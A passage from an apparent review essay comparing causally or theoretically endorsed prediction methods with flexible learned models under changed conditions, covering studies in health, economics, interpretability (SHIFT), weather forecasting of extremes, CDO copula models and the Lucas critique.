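Exposure alone is the safest choice as long as exposure keeps producing illness in the same way. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) proved a general version of this in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*. If the relation between the target and some set of features stays the same in the new conditions, no predictor has a smaller worst-case error than the best one using only those features. In the example, temperature might stop carrying any information about severity, and no predictor could then have an error below 1. Every predictor therefore has a worst-case error of at least 1, and predicting from exposure alone never gives an error above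 1.

People may care more about the average error than the worst case. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also studied the average, in a model where the strength of a symptom's link to the target varies at random from setting to setting. Using only the stable features was better on average when the link was as likely to be negative as positive. When the link was usually positive, using only the stable features was better only if the link's strength varied enough. In the infection example, suppose the link averages 1, its value in training, with a standard deviation of s across settings. The error with both features then averages 0.2 + 1.28s², so using exposure alone is better on average only if s is more than about 0.79.

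This supports the claim about predictability well, but it supports a claim about accuracy less strongly. Someone who knows only that exposure still causes illness in the same way can forecast an error of 1 for the causal predictor, whatever happens to temperatures. To forecast the other predictor's error, they would need to know how the link with temperature had changed and by how much. But they can't confirm from the training data that exposure still works in the same way. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that this is an assumption about the new conditions, and doubt that any useful guarantee is possible without one like it.

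### A test on sixteen real tasks

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested the idea on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They trained each model on some groups of people, such as residents of certain American regions, and then tested its predictions for a group left out of training.

The researchers sorted each task's features by reading medical and social research and consulting a doctor. They called a feature *causal* only if it almost certainly affected the target and the target was unlikely to affect it. The *arguably causal* features included these and any others that probably or plausibly affected the target, even if the target might also affect them. *Anti-causal* features were effects of the target. In the diabetes task, the causal features were sex, education, past smoking and marital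 status. Obesity, diet and exercise were only arguably causal, because people with diabetes often change how they live. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal.

Models that used every feature were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, on both familiar and new groups. Models that used arguably causal features came next, and those that used only strictly causal features came last. Accuracy usually fell when models were applied to new groups. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller for models that used every feature. It was clearly smaller for the causal models in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, because they predicted the most common outcome for nearly everyone.

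The size of the fall varied a good deal between tasks. It was roughly four to five percentage points for diabetes and one to two for unemployment. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, used the same three groups of features on eight datasets from the benchmark collection that supplied most of Nastl and Hardt's tasks. These are their average accuracies for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees:

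| Features used | Familiar groups | New groups | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 11.3 |
| Causal and arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 8.1 |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 8.2 |

Keeping only the near-certain causes hurt performance, but dropping only the features that nobody could plausibly call a cause made almost no difference. With three of the other four training methods that Reddy and colleagues tried, models using only the arguably causal features did slightly better in new groups than models using all the features. In 15 of their 16 tasks, Nastl and Hardt likewise couldn't distinguish the drop in performance with one set from the drop with the other. This is a weak test in some tasks because the two sets are nearly the same. In the food stamps task, for example, 25 of the 28 features were at least arguably causal. But in the two tasks about intensive-care patients,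 only 1,445 of 7,491 were.

Nastl and Hardt knew they might have misclassified some features, so they trained about 468,000 further models, most of them to check for this. They removed one feature at a time from the causal set and added one at a time to the arguably causal set. They also drew 500 random sets of features for each of 14 tasks. Almost none of these sets did significantly better in new groups than the full set of features.

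The exceptions came from predicting whether pupils at a new school would answer a question correctly. Some models did better without the feature that recorded which skill, such as rounding, the question tested. The skill obviously affects whether a pupil gets the answer right, and teachers would approve of using it. The researchers couldn't explain why leaving it out helped.

In the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could try them, algorithms designed to find stable relations never did better than ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. Peters and colleagues' algorithm found a cause in only one of the six tasks it was tried on.

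These results are evidence against preferring features because they are causes, but weaker evidence about approval in general. A doctor would use high blood pressure as a sign of diabetes, even knowing that it is an effect of the disease. So a model with all the features might be closer to what doctors endorse than one restricted to sex, schooling, past smoking and marital status.

### How the theory and the result can both hold

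The infection example shows several ways a correct theory could lead to disappointing predictions. One is that real changes may be more like the worse thermometers than like the drug that reversed the link with fever. Nastl and Hardt found support for this in simulations where they knew the true causes and controlled the size of the change. Using all the features gave the best accuracy unless the change was strong and affected only the anti-causal features, in which case the causes alone did better.

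The known causes may also explain very little. In seven of the 16 real tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common answer. Such a model can be stable and predictable without being very useful.

Unmeasured causes can also change, as when the more dangerous strain arrived. Reddy and colleagues think this explains Nastl and Hardt's result. In the food stamps task, for example, a state's economic policies might affect both household income and who receives the stamps, but the data don't record those policies. Reddy and colleagues simulated a case in which the outcome rose with a feature within every group, but a model trained on all the groups together learned that it fell. Adding another feature that was related to the hidden factor, but had no effect on the outcome, largely corrected the model. A feature that isn't a cause can therefore improve predictions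 by standing in for an unmeasured cause.

Their evidence that this happened in the real data is less convincing. They estimated how much the relation between features and outcome differed between groups, but seven of the eight estimates are well above one bit. An outcome with two possible values can't carry more than one bit, so something must be wrong with the estimates. They also asked a language model, GPT-4o, to suggest possible hidden factors. The explanation is still plausible, because few datasets contain every cause of something like poverty or illness.

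Sometimes the causal relation itself differs between places. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee but did much less in California. Someone who correctly identified class size as a cause in Tennessee would still have made a poor forecast for California.

### When causal knowledge pays

In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) calculated when leaving out features reduces error, using an example with two causes and two symptoms of a disease. In the new conditions, both causes and one symptom shift by an amount t, measured in standard deviations of the noise, while the other symptom depends on the disease as before. A predictor that uses only the causes has a squared error of 1 at every t. Adding the stable symptom lowers this to 1/2. Using all four features gives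 1/3 + t²/9, which is the lowest of the three errors until t reaches about 1.2 and exceeds the causes-only error once t passes about 2.4.

The best choice of features for large changes therefore includes a symptom. People need to know which relations will stay the same, and a list of causes gives only part of that information. For instance, a doctor who knows that skin colour differs between two populations can disregard the signs of disease that depend on it and keep the others.

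An algorithm that has to find the causes can miss one. In the same example, if the training data come from two settings that differ only in the first cause, the algorithm of Peters and colleagues returns only that cause. A predictor built on that result ignores the second cause, so its error grows without limit as the second cause shifts.

Causal knowledge is much more useful when combined with a few results from the new conditions. People can use it to draw up a short list of candidate predictors, then choose between them using the new data. Kostin and colleagues proved that the number of new cases needed to choose between two candidates is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between their squared errors, and that no algorithm can reliably choose with far fewer. In their example, Δ is 5/6 when t = 3 but only 1/18 when t = 1, so the smaller shift takes about 15 times as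 many cases. A wrong choice also matters much less under the smaller shift, because it adds only 1/18 to the error. Someone who must choose a method before seeing any results from the new conditions can't use this approach, and that is the situation where approval is supposed to be most useful.

Some recent systems use causal knowledge to guide their choice of features rather than to strictly limit it. *CAFE* (2026) describes a program that uses an approximate causal map to build new features for a predictor. On American census data, it kept between 91% and 95% of its original performance when the researchers moved it from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of those three tests, a rival program that built features from correlations did worse than a model with no new features. Under artificial changes to the data, CAFE's performance fell a quarter to a third as much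 as its strongest rivals' did, but the researchers designed those changes to leave the causal relations intact.

In intensive care, *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) reports high accuracy for a model that used only direct causes. The model was trained on patients aged 75 or younger and tested on older ones. The researchers concede that the features they left out may contain information that the causes don't. In both projects, an algorithm might use causal structure without anyone judging whether the finished method was sensible, so they provide more direct evidence about using causes than about human approval.

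Expert knowledge clearly helped in another hospital case, from a 2019 study by Nestor and colleagues that Nastl and Hardt cite. Models trained on records from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate after the hospital changed its computer system in 2008, because the new system recorded measurements differently. Accuracy held up surprisingly well when the researchers first grouped the raw measurements into clinical concepts that experts had defined. The experts knew that two differently labelled entries could describe the same thing about a patient, which a model trained only on the old records could not learn.

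### Removing features that people judge irrelevant

A language model's features don't come with names like "blood pressure", so researchers have to find them inside the model before anyone can approve or reject them. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to do this called SHIFT, in which a person inspects the features behind a classifier's decisions and removes the irrelevant ones.

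A classifier learned to tell professors from nurses by reading short biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could do equally well by using profession or gender. As with the huskies that always stood on snow, the training data did not show which rule was right. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

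The classifier used the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Single neurons in such models usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that rewrite the activity in terms of features people can more easily interpret. At each point in the model, they express the activity x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a fixed direction that represents one feature, and each f measures how active that feature is. Most f values are zero for any given text, which is why the method is called sparse. The term b is the same for all texts, and ε is whatever the features don't capture.

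The researchers then estimated how much the classifier's error on the training data would change if they set each feature to zero. For each of the 67 features with large effects, they looked at the passages that activated it most and the words it made the model more or less likely to produce. They judged 55 irrelevant to a person's profession, including some that promoted words associated with women, and switched all 55 off. They used no labelled examples beyond the original training data.

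The table compares the result with several alternatives on the balanced test. A classifier that ignored gender would match a person's gender 50% of the time. The worst group is whichever of the four kinds of people the classifier got wrong most often.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Match with gender | Correct in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Without the features people rejected | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
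| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Without the 55 features most responsible for gender | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Without the 55 neurons most responsible for gender | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Limited to a list of chosen concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

People's judgement alone closed about 85% of the gap between the original classifier and the one trained on balanced data, and retraining closed the rest. Retraining used the same biased biographies, so it could have taught the classifier to rely on gender again, but it didn't.

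The two rows about features and neurons "most responsible for gender" are useful controls. For these, Marks and colleagues chose what to remove using labels from the balanced data, which the human judges didn't have. The judges did as well on average as the method that picked features this way, and better in the worst group. The researchers abandoned the version in which people judged neurons, because almost none of the neurons made sense to the judges. The judges had the same knowledge about professions in both cases, but could use it only when they understood the model's parts.

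This is closer to a fair test of endorsement than the 16 tasks, because nothing in the training data favoured profession over gender, so the choice depended on people's judgement. But the test was unusually favourable in two ways. The link between gender and profession disappeared completely, as when temperature stopped depending on severity in the infection example. The judges had also designed the experiment, so they knew that gender was the misleading cue. A stricter version would use judges who didn't know what would change, and would ask them to forecast the classifier's errors before seeing any results.

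The features may also describe the model incompletely. The autoencoders left between 1% and 15% of the variation in its activity unexplained, and a person can't reject a shortcut hidden in that remainder. Marks and colleagues note that training autoencoders takes a lot of computation, and that much of their evidence about the quality of the features is a matter of judgement. They tested SHIFT on one pair of professions in a model with 70 million parameters, far fewer than later systems have.

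The judges were deciding which features were relevant to a profession, not which ones caused it. A biography mentions patients because its subject is a nurse, so those words are effects of the profession. A rule that allowed only causes would have left the classifier with no features to use.

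## Accepted theories against learned predictors in new conditions

A theory specifies which features are relevant and how to combine them, so people can apply it to cases unlike any in their data. Economists and weather forecasters both have accepted theories, and can now also use flexible models fitted only for accuracy. In economics, the theories have held up better in new conditions. In weather forecasting, which approach does better depends on how researchers score the forecasts, and a recent comparison of heat forecasts favours the flexible models.

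### Predicting what a lottery is worth

Someone might value a 50% chance of winning $10 as much as a sure payment of $4. The $4 is then the lottery's *certainty equivalent* for that person. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) examines how well a model fitted to one group of experimental subjects predicts the certainty equivalents of another. The data cover lotteries with two possible prizes and come from 44 groups in 14 earlier papers.

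They tried two economic theories. *Expected utility theory* assumes that people weight the usefulness of each prize by its probability. The version they used has one adjustable number, for aversion to risk. *Cumulative prospect theory* also allows people to misjudge probabilities and to treat losses differently from gains. It values a lottery that pays z₁ with probability p, and z₂ otherwise, at

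w(p)v(z₁) + (1 − w(p))v(z₂)

Here v(z) is the value a person places on a prize z. It equals z^α for gains and −(−z)^β for losses. The weight the person gives to a probability p is w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ). Fitting the theory means choosing α, β, γ and δ.

Andrews and colleagues compared the theories with two machine-learning methods, which they call black boxes. A *random forest* averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts lotteries into groups with yes-or-no questions and predicts one number for each group. *Kernel regression* relies most on the answers people gave to similar lotteries. The theories and the black boxes all used the two prizes and the probability as features, whereas in Nastl and Hardt's tests some models had fewer features than others.

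When the researchers trained and tested the models within a single group, each black box beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, though the margins were small. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times that of the random forest, and expected utility theory's was 1.21 times. In familiar conditions, then, the random forest, which nobody had endorsed, predicted only slightly better than prospect theory.

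### Forecasting the error in a new group

A model's *transfer error* is its error on a new domain after someone has fitted it to other domains. Here each group of subjects is a domain. Transfer errors are hard to compare across groups, because some groups disagree more about the same lottery and nobody could predict their answers well. Andrews and colleagues therefore also define

normalized transfer error = transfer error ÷ lowest error that any of the models achieves when fitted to the new group itself

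A value of 1 means the model did as well as the best model researchers could have picked using data from the new group. A value of 2 means its error was twice as large. A third measure, *transfer deterioration*, divides the model's error by its own error after refitting to data from the new group, so it shows how much refitting would help.

The researchers then used past transfers to forecast future ones. They fitted each model to one of the 44 groups at a time and tested it on each of the other 43, which gave 44 × 43 = 1,892 errors per model. The *forecast interval* runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of these errors and should contain the model's error in a group not yet observed.

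If the new group comes from the same source as the old ones, the interval has at least about an 81% chance of containing the next error, rather than the 90% one might expect. With the new group included, there are 45 groups and 45 × 44 = 1,980 pairs of a training group and a test group, and the next transfer is equally likely to be any of those pairs. Only 1,892 of them, a fraction of 43/45, involve no unobserved group. In the worst case, all the remaining pairs have errors above the upper limit, so the chance of staying below that limit is at least 0.95 × 43/45, or about 90.8%. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit, so the chance of staying within both is at least 2 × 0.908 − 1, or about 81%.

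The 81% interval for normalized transfer error ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The lower ends are the same because the random forest sometimes transferred almost perfectly, but its bad transfers were much worse. The random forest's error was sometimes far larger than prospect theory's and rarely far smaller.

This is unusually direct evidence about predictability, because people could write down the interval as a forecast before seeing the new group. Prospect theory's performance was easier to forecast, even for someone who knew only its results in 44 groups. The forecast assumes that the new group resembles a random draw from the same source. Andrews and colleagues relaxed this assumption by letting the new group come from a different source, and compared the two methods' worst cases for each degree of difference. Prospect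 theory's upper limit never exceeded the random forest's.

The advantage shrank when the researchers trained the models on three groups instead of one. Black boxes tuned to predict well within the training group transferred worse than those with default settings.

### When the theory helped

One of the 14 papers covered subjects in 30 countries. Those in 29 countries valued the same 27 lotteries, and those in the other valued 23 of them. When Andrews and colleagues repeated their analysis with these countries as the domains, they could not distinguish the theories' intervals for transfer error from those of the black boxes. Some differences remained on the other two measures, but prospect theory and the random forest were closer than before.

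So the theories had little advantage when different people judged the same lotteries, but they were useful when the lotteries were new. Andrews and colleagues show why with a simple example. Suppose people in the training group value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. Expected utility theory can fit this with a suitable level of risk aversion, and a decision tree can fit it by predicting $3 for every lottery. If people in another group value the same lottery at $4, both models are wrong by $1. Now suppose a third group is given a lottery that pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, and values it at $11. The theory predicts just under $11. The tree still predicts $3, even though the lottery always pays at least $10.

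A theory of risk connects people's behaviour in one lottery with their behaviour in another, and the decision tree had no such connection. But the theory can't show that people in the next group are more willing to take risks. Any advantage of endorsed methods may therefore be larger when people meet new kinds of cases than when the answers to familiar cases change.

The random forest's failures were also fairly easy to foresee. Andrews and colleagues tried to predict the ratio of its transfer error to prospect theory's from facts about the lotteries, without using how people had valued them. The best predictor had 70% less squared error than a constant guess. Even knowing only whether the prizes varied across the training lotteries helped. In three groups, every lottery had the same pair of prizes and only the probability varied. When the researchers trained the models on one of those groups,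 the random forest's error was on average about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with about 1.4 times for all other training groups. Someone who had checked the training lotteries could have expected the worst failures without understanding how the forest made its predictions.

### Advice on paying families to send children to school

Policy offers a harder test, because advisers have to predict what people will do under a programme that doesn't exist yet. Liang, who also worked on the lottery study, reviews the evidence in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) and writes that structural models gave better policy recommendations in new contexts than black-box methods did. Structural models predict behaviour from assumptions about how people make choices. Liang adds that researchers need more evidence to establish how broadly the advantage applies.

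The underlying study supports this less clearly. Gechter, Samii and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference*, imagined an adviser deciding which Moroccan families to pay for keeping their children in school. The adviser could use results from an experiment in Mexico and data on Moroccan families who received no payments. The researchers then scored the advice against a real experiment in Morocco, counting both the rise in enrolment and the cost. They compared four methods:

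| Method | Advice or result |
|---|---|
| Average effects in Mexico by age and sex | Pay for 13% of children; tied for best |
| Random forest trained on the Mexican experiment | Significantly worse than the averages by age and sex |
| Flexible structural model | Only slightly better than paying for every child |
| Structural model of families planning year by year | Pay for almost no one; tied for best |

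The random forest's advice raised enrolment by one percentage point more than the advice based on age and sex, but the extra payments cost more than the gain was worth. Gechter and colleagues suspect that the forest had learned peculiarities of the Mexican programme, a problem they call *contextual overfitting*. The flexible structural model overfitted too, even though it came from economic theory.

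A table of averages did as well as the best theory, and one theory did badly. The task was also easy for the successful structural model, because the payments were barely worthwhile for any child in Morocco and the model's recommendation was close to paying nobody. Gechter and colleagues describe these results as preliminary, and they cover only one pair of countries, although the researchers had data from seven programmes. The study gives stronger evidence that an elaborate pattern from one country may fail in another than it gives that accepted theory prevents this failure.

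### Weather beyond the local record

Traditional weather forecasts come from physics-based models, which start from current conditions and solve equations for how the atmosphere changes. Learned models instead find patterns in decades of past weather. Forecasters have used the equations for much longer than they have used neural networks, and they understand the equations far better than a network's internal calculations.

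*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared physics-based and learned models on weather more extreme than any in the training data for the same place. A heat record was a temperature above the highest value for that location and calendar month between 1979 and 2017, the period that supplied most of the learned models' training data. The researchers found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in the data for 2020. A single event often broke records at many neighbouring locations.

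Zhang and colleagues found that most of the learned models forecast better than HRES, the leading European physics-based model, on all weather combined. For record-breaking weather alone, HRES had smaller errors at nearly every forecast length. The learned models tended to forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The researchers concluded that these models behave as if they had a soft upper limit near the most extreme weather in their training data.

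The way such models are trained may also explain at least part of this pattern. Developers usually train them to minimise squared error, and the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the local record is 40°C, and there is a 10% chance of 42°C tomorrow and a 90% chance of 34°C. The best forecast by this measure is 34.8°C. On days when the temperature reaches 42°C, that forecast is 7.2 degrees too low, and the error would be larger if the hotter outcome were hotter still. This would look like a failure to extrapolate, even if the forecaster knew the probabilities exactly.

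Scoring only the days when a record occurred also rewards exaggeration. Someone who forecast 42°C every day would have no error on those days, but their mean squared error over all days would be 57.6, compared with 5.76 for the forecast of 34.8°C. Statisticians call this problem the *forecaster's dilemma*. Zhang and colleagues knew about it and ran further checks, including one that counted false alarms as well as missed records, and HRES still scored better.

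### Misses, false alarms and probabilities

Zhang then worked with a different team on *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared HRES with three learned models on records set in 2022. The table gives the study's error rates as counts per 100 records that occurred, combining forecasts made one to ten days ahead. A false alarm is a forecast of a record that didn't happen.

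| Model | Heat: caught | Heat: false alarms | Cold: caught | Cold: false alarms | Wind: caught | Wind: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 53 | 99 | 51 | 43 | 38 | 62 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 30 | 30 | 18 | 9 | 19 |
| Aurora | 27 | 11 | 35 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 18 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 |

HRES caught the most records of every kind and gave the most false alarms. For heat, it caught about 26 more records than Aurora but gave about 88 more false alarms. HRES is the better choice for a city if missing a heat record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, and Aurora is better if it does less.

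The ranking changed with the score for the same reason. HRES usually did best when Biegert and colleagues scored only the records that occurred. On a score that penalises false alarms more than misses, it did worse than all three learned models on longer-range forecasts. The models differed much less in how well their forecasts separated days with records from other days. Most of the difference in scores came from how often each model forecast a record, and people can partly correct for that if they know how much a model tends to over- or under-forecast records.

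*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) made such a correction before comparing models. It reports that learned models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, gave the most informative forecasts of extreme weather in most settings. The ranking hardly changed when the threshold for an extreme was raised to the historical record. But the correction used the outcomes of the same forecasts, so the comparison measures how informative the forecasts could be, not how useful they were to people at the time.

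A forecast can also avoid the problem by giving probabilities. Physics-based forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions to produce an *ensemble* of possible futures. Some newer learned models also produce ensembles. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them with the European physics-based ensemble on forecasts of heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead.

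Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext2, one of the learned models. In forecasts made three days ahead, WeatherNext2's probabilities for records had a 24% lower Brier score than the physics-based ensemble's. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none), so lower is better. WeatherNext2's probabilities were also closer to how often records occurred. Records were 1.48 times as frequent as the physics-based ensemble predicted and 0.97 times as frequent as WeatherNext2 predicted.

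This is evidence against the general claim that endorsed methods are more predictable. People relying on WeatherNext2 could better anticipate how often its forecasts would be wrong, although its developers had fitted it to past weather rather than to equations that experts accept. A method can give reliable warnings about its uncertainty even if no one understands how it produces them.

The physics-based ensemble improved a great deal when Wessel and colleagues adjusted it with a simple statistical formula fitted to its errors in 2018 and 2019. The share of records that exceeded every forecast then fell to between 9% and 16%, about the same as for WeatherNext2. But the adjusted probabilities of a record were too high, and they were still less accurate than the learned models'. Although people had endorsed the physics for good reasons, the forecasts benefited from a correction based only on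 past results.

The ranking also depended on which temperature reconstruction the researchers treated as true. Forecasting centres reconstruct temperatures between weather stations, and their reconstructions disagree about extremes. One contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and another contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The learned models clearly won on the reconstruction that matched their final training, while results on the other were mixed. Wessel and colleagues also tested the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. The learned models won again by a smaller margin, with 50% to 52% of station records exceeding all their forecasts, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble.

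### Storms stronger than those in training

Weather that breaks a local record may still resemble weather from elsewhere in a model's global training data. A temperature that London has never reached may be ordinary in Madrid, and a model might apply what it learned from Madrid to London. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, possibly because similar weather systems had produced extreme rain elsewhere. Storms stronger than any in the training data are a harder test.

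In a 2026 presentation, Zhang and colleagues noted that learned models had forecast the paths of tropical cyclones more accurately than HRES. In earlier studies, though, these models had made larger errors about the storms' strength than physics-based forecasts did. An unusually strong storm can follow an ordinary path, so a model's accurate path forecasts aren't good evidence of how well it would forecast storms of unprecedented strength.

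Training data seem to matter here. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that FourCastNet, another learned model, forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included them. They suggest using physics-based simulations to create training examples of extremes that nobody has yet observed. A learned model could then benefit from accepted theory without built-in equations. Wessel and colleagues, who tested only temperature, consider it an open question whether learned models can forecast cyclones and rainfall beyond the historical record.

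### Theory, simplicity and approval

Prospect theory's advantage might come from its simplicity rather than from being a good theory, since it has four adjustable numbers and a random forest can have thousands of branches. Some evidence supports this. Economic models with fewer adjustable numbers generally lost less accuracy when Andrews and colleagues applied them to a new group. In Morocco, a simple table of averages did as well as the best structural model.

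Simplicity can't be the whole explanation, because prospect theory is flexible despite having only four parameters. Liang describes a test in which researchers fitted it to randomly generated patterns of answers. They scored it from 0, for a model that can fit any pattern, to 1, for a model that fits no better than a crude baseline. Prospect theory scored 0.28 on lotteries with two prizes. It could have fitted many kinds of behaviour that people don't show, so its good fit on these lotteries is only weak evidence that the theory is right. The weather comparisons also separate theory from simplicity, because a physics-based model is built on theory but is far from simple.

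Experts also have evidence for their theories from outside the training data. Prospect theory gained support partly because it predicted people's choices better than expected utility theory did, and the physics behind weather forecasts has passed many more tests. This longer record of success may help explain why a theory does well in a new group or an unusual season. The form of prospect theory came from decades of earlier research on how people choose, whereas the random forest only had data from one group of subjects.

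Nobody in these studies approved or rejected the fitted models one by one. The economists and meteorologists compared accepted theories with learned models, but every accepted model also had a theory and that theory's past successes behind it. They didn't test a formula with four adjustable numbers that economists find implausible, or two physics-based models that had equal records but were not both trusted by experts. Without such comparisons, we can't attribute the random forest's wider interval to a lack of human approval.

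## Endorsed methods that failed when conditions changed

Methods that experts approved of have sometimes failed. Banks trusted loan default models that failed in the 2007–2009 financial crisis. Macroeconomists designed models to withstand policy changes, and some proved less stable than the older kind of model. Doctors gave heart patients drugs for a reason that made medical sense, and the drugs raised the death rate. The claim about endorsed methods is mainly about predicting how they will behave, so it matters whether anyone who understood these methods had said where they would fail.

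### Loans that default together

A *collateralised debt obligation* (CDO) is a pool of loans or bonds whose income goes to investors in slices, called *tranches*. The lowest tranche absorbs losses until it is wiped out, and then the next one up does. The top tranche is safe unless a large part of the pool defaults, so its value depends on how likely the loans are to default together.

That is hard to measure, because mass defaults are rare. Li (1999), in *On Default Correlation*, proposed estimating from market prices, such as those of risky bonds, how long each borrower is likely to last before defaulting. A *copula*, a function that joins separate probability distributions into one, then links these survival times. In the version that became standard, the one-factor Gaussian copula, each borrower i has a score

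Xᵢ = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ

Here M is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and Zᵢ is borrower i's own circumstances. M and the Zᵢ are independent standard normal variables. A borrower defaults if their score falls below a threshold, which the analyst sets to match that borrower's probability of default. The crucial assumption is that one fixed correlation, ρ, describes how strongly borrowers are linked in good times and bad.

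Suppose two loans each have a 5% chance of default. If they are independent, both default 0.25% of the time. If ρ = 0.3, both default 0.71% of the time. The link matters much more in a large pool. Imagine a top tranche that loses money only if more than 20% of a very large pool of such loans defaults. On average, 5% of the loans default in every row of this table:

| Correlation ρ | Chance that the top tranche loses money |
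|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.011% (about 1 in 8,800) |
| 0.1 | 0.37% (about 1 in 270) |
| 0.3 | 4.3% (about 1 in 23) |

An analyst who assumed a correlation of 0.05 when the true value was 0.3 would underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly 400. Misjudging the default risk of individual loans has a similar effect. If the correlation stays at 0.1 but each loan has a 10% chance of default instead of 5%, the tranche's chance of a loss rises from 0.37% to 6.3%.

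Before the crisis, analysts used this model for most synthetic CDOs, which consist of insurance-like contracts on loans instead of the loans themselves. It was quick to compute and reduced a very hard question to one number that traders could quote to each other. Rating agencies used related models to decide which tranches deserved their top grade, AAA.

Then house prices fell across the United States, and borrowers in regions that had seemed unrelated stopped paying at the same time. Standard & Poor's had estimated a 0.12% chance that an AAA-rated CDO would default within five years. About 28% of them defaulted, according to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), more than 200 times the forecast. Newspapers widely blamed the Gaussian copula for the crisis, and Meissner, in *Valuing CDOs with the Gaussian Copula*, asks whether it deserved the blame. The ratings alone don't show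 whether the copula was at fault, because the agencies had also underestimated how many individual mortgages would fail, and either mistake can make a top tranche look far too safe.

Experts had identified the weak point well before the crisis. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann showed in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2002) that two models can have the same distribution for each risk and the same correlation between the risks, yet give different probabilities of extreme losses coinciding. In a Gaussian copula, if one loan defaults, the chance that another does too falls towards zero as the loans get safer. With ρ = 0.3, that chance is 14% for two loans that each have a 5% risk of default, but only 1.5% for loans with a 0.1% risk. The model therefore assigns a low probability to a crisis in which very safe borrowers default together.

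Traders could also see that different tranches of the same pool required different values of ρ to match their market prices. Many practitioners suspected a flaw in the model, while others thought the differences revealed something real about the tranches. *Valuing Credit Derivatives Using an Implied Copula Approach* (Hull and White, 2006) offered a replacement that matched the prices of actively traded tranches exactly. But a model fitted to market prices also inherits the crash probability implied by those prices. Experts knew what kind of event would break the standard model, but could infer little from this about when one would come.

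### Economic models under a new policy

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that the forecasting models of the time were poor guides to new policies. Many of them assumed that people predict inflation from its past values in a fixed way:

πᵉₜ = α₁πₜ₋₁ + α₂πₜ₋₂ + … + αₖπₜ₋ₖ

Here πᵉₜ is the inflation people expect in period t, and the α's are weights that economists estimate from past data. But the best weights depend on what the central bank does. Suppose 90% of one year's inflation usually carries over into the next, so that after a year of 10% inflation people expect 9%. If the central bank then becomes stricter and lets only 30% carry over, people who notice the change will expect 3%, but the model will still predict that they expect 9%. Economists call this argument the *Lucas critique*.

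Economists responded to the Lucas critique with models that start from the aims and constraints of households and firms. People in these models look ahead and have *rational expectations*, meaning their forecasts are as good as the model's own. Economists hoped the models' "deep" parameters, which describe how people make decisions, would stay the same when policy changed. *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?* (Estrella and Fuhrer, 1999) calls the critique one of the most widely accepted principles in economics and one of those economists most often ignore in practice, and points out that few people had tested it.

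Estrella and Fuhrer used US data from 1966 to 1997. In October 1979, under a new chairman, Paul Volcker, the Federal Reserve changed how it set interest rates. The errors of an equation that had described its earlier decisions then more than doubled. Only some formal tests detected the break, but the researchers knew from the historical record that policy had changed. They also allowed for possible breaks in 1982, when the Federal Reserve returned to procedures like its old ones, and in 1987, when Alan Greenspan became chairman.

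They compared three small models of inflation, output and interest rates. The *backward-looking* model predicted inflation and output from their past values. Lucas had criticised this type of model, although economists had proposed this version only recently. The two *forward-looking* models came from theories of how people plan ahead, and used expected future values instead. One of them also let the effects of random shocks persist from quarter to quarter.

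Estrella and Fuhrer tested whether each model's equations for inflation and output stayed the same after policy changed. The table gives the p-value for each test, which is the probability of seeing at least this much apparent change if the equations had been stable. A low p-value is evidence that the model broke down.
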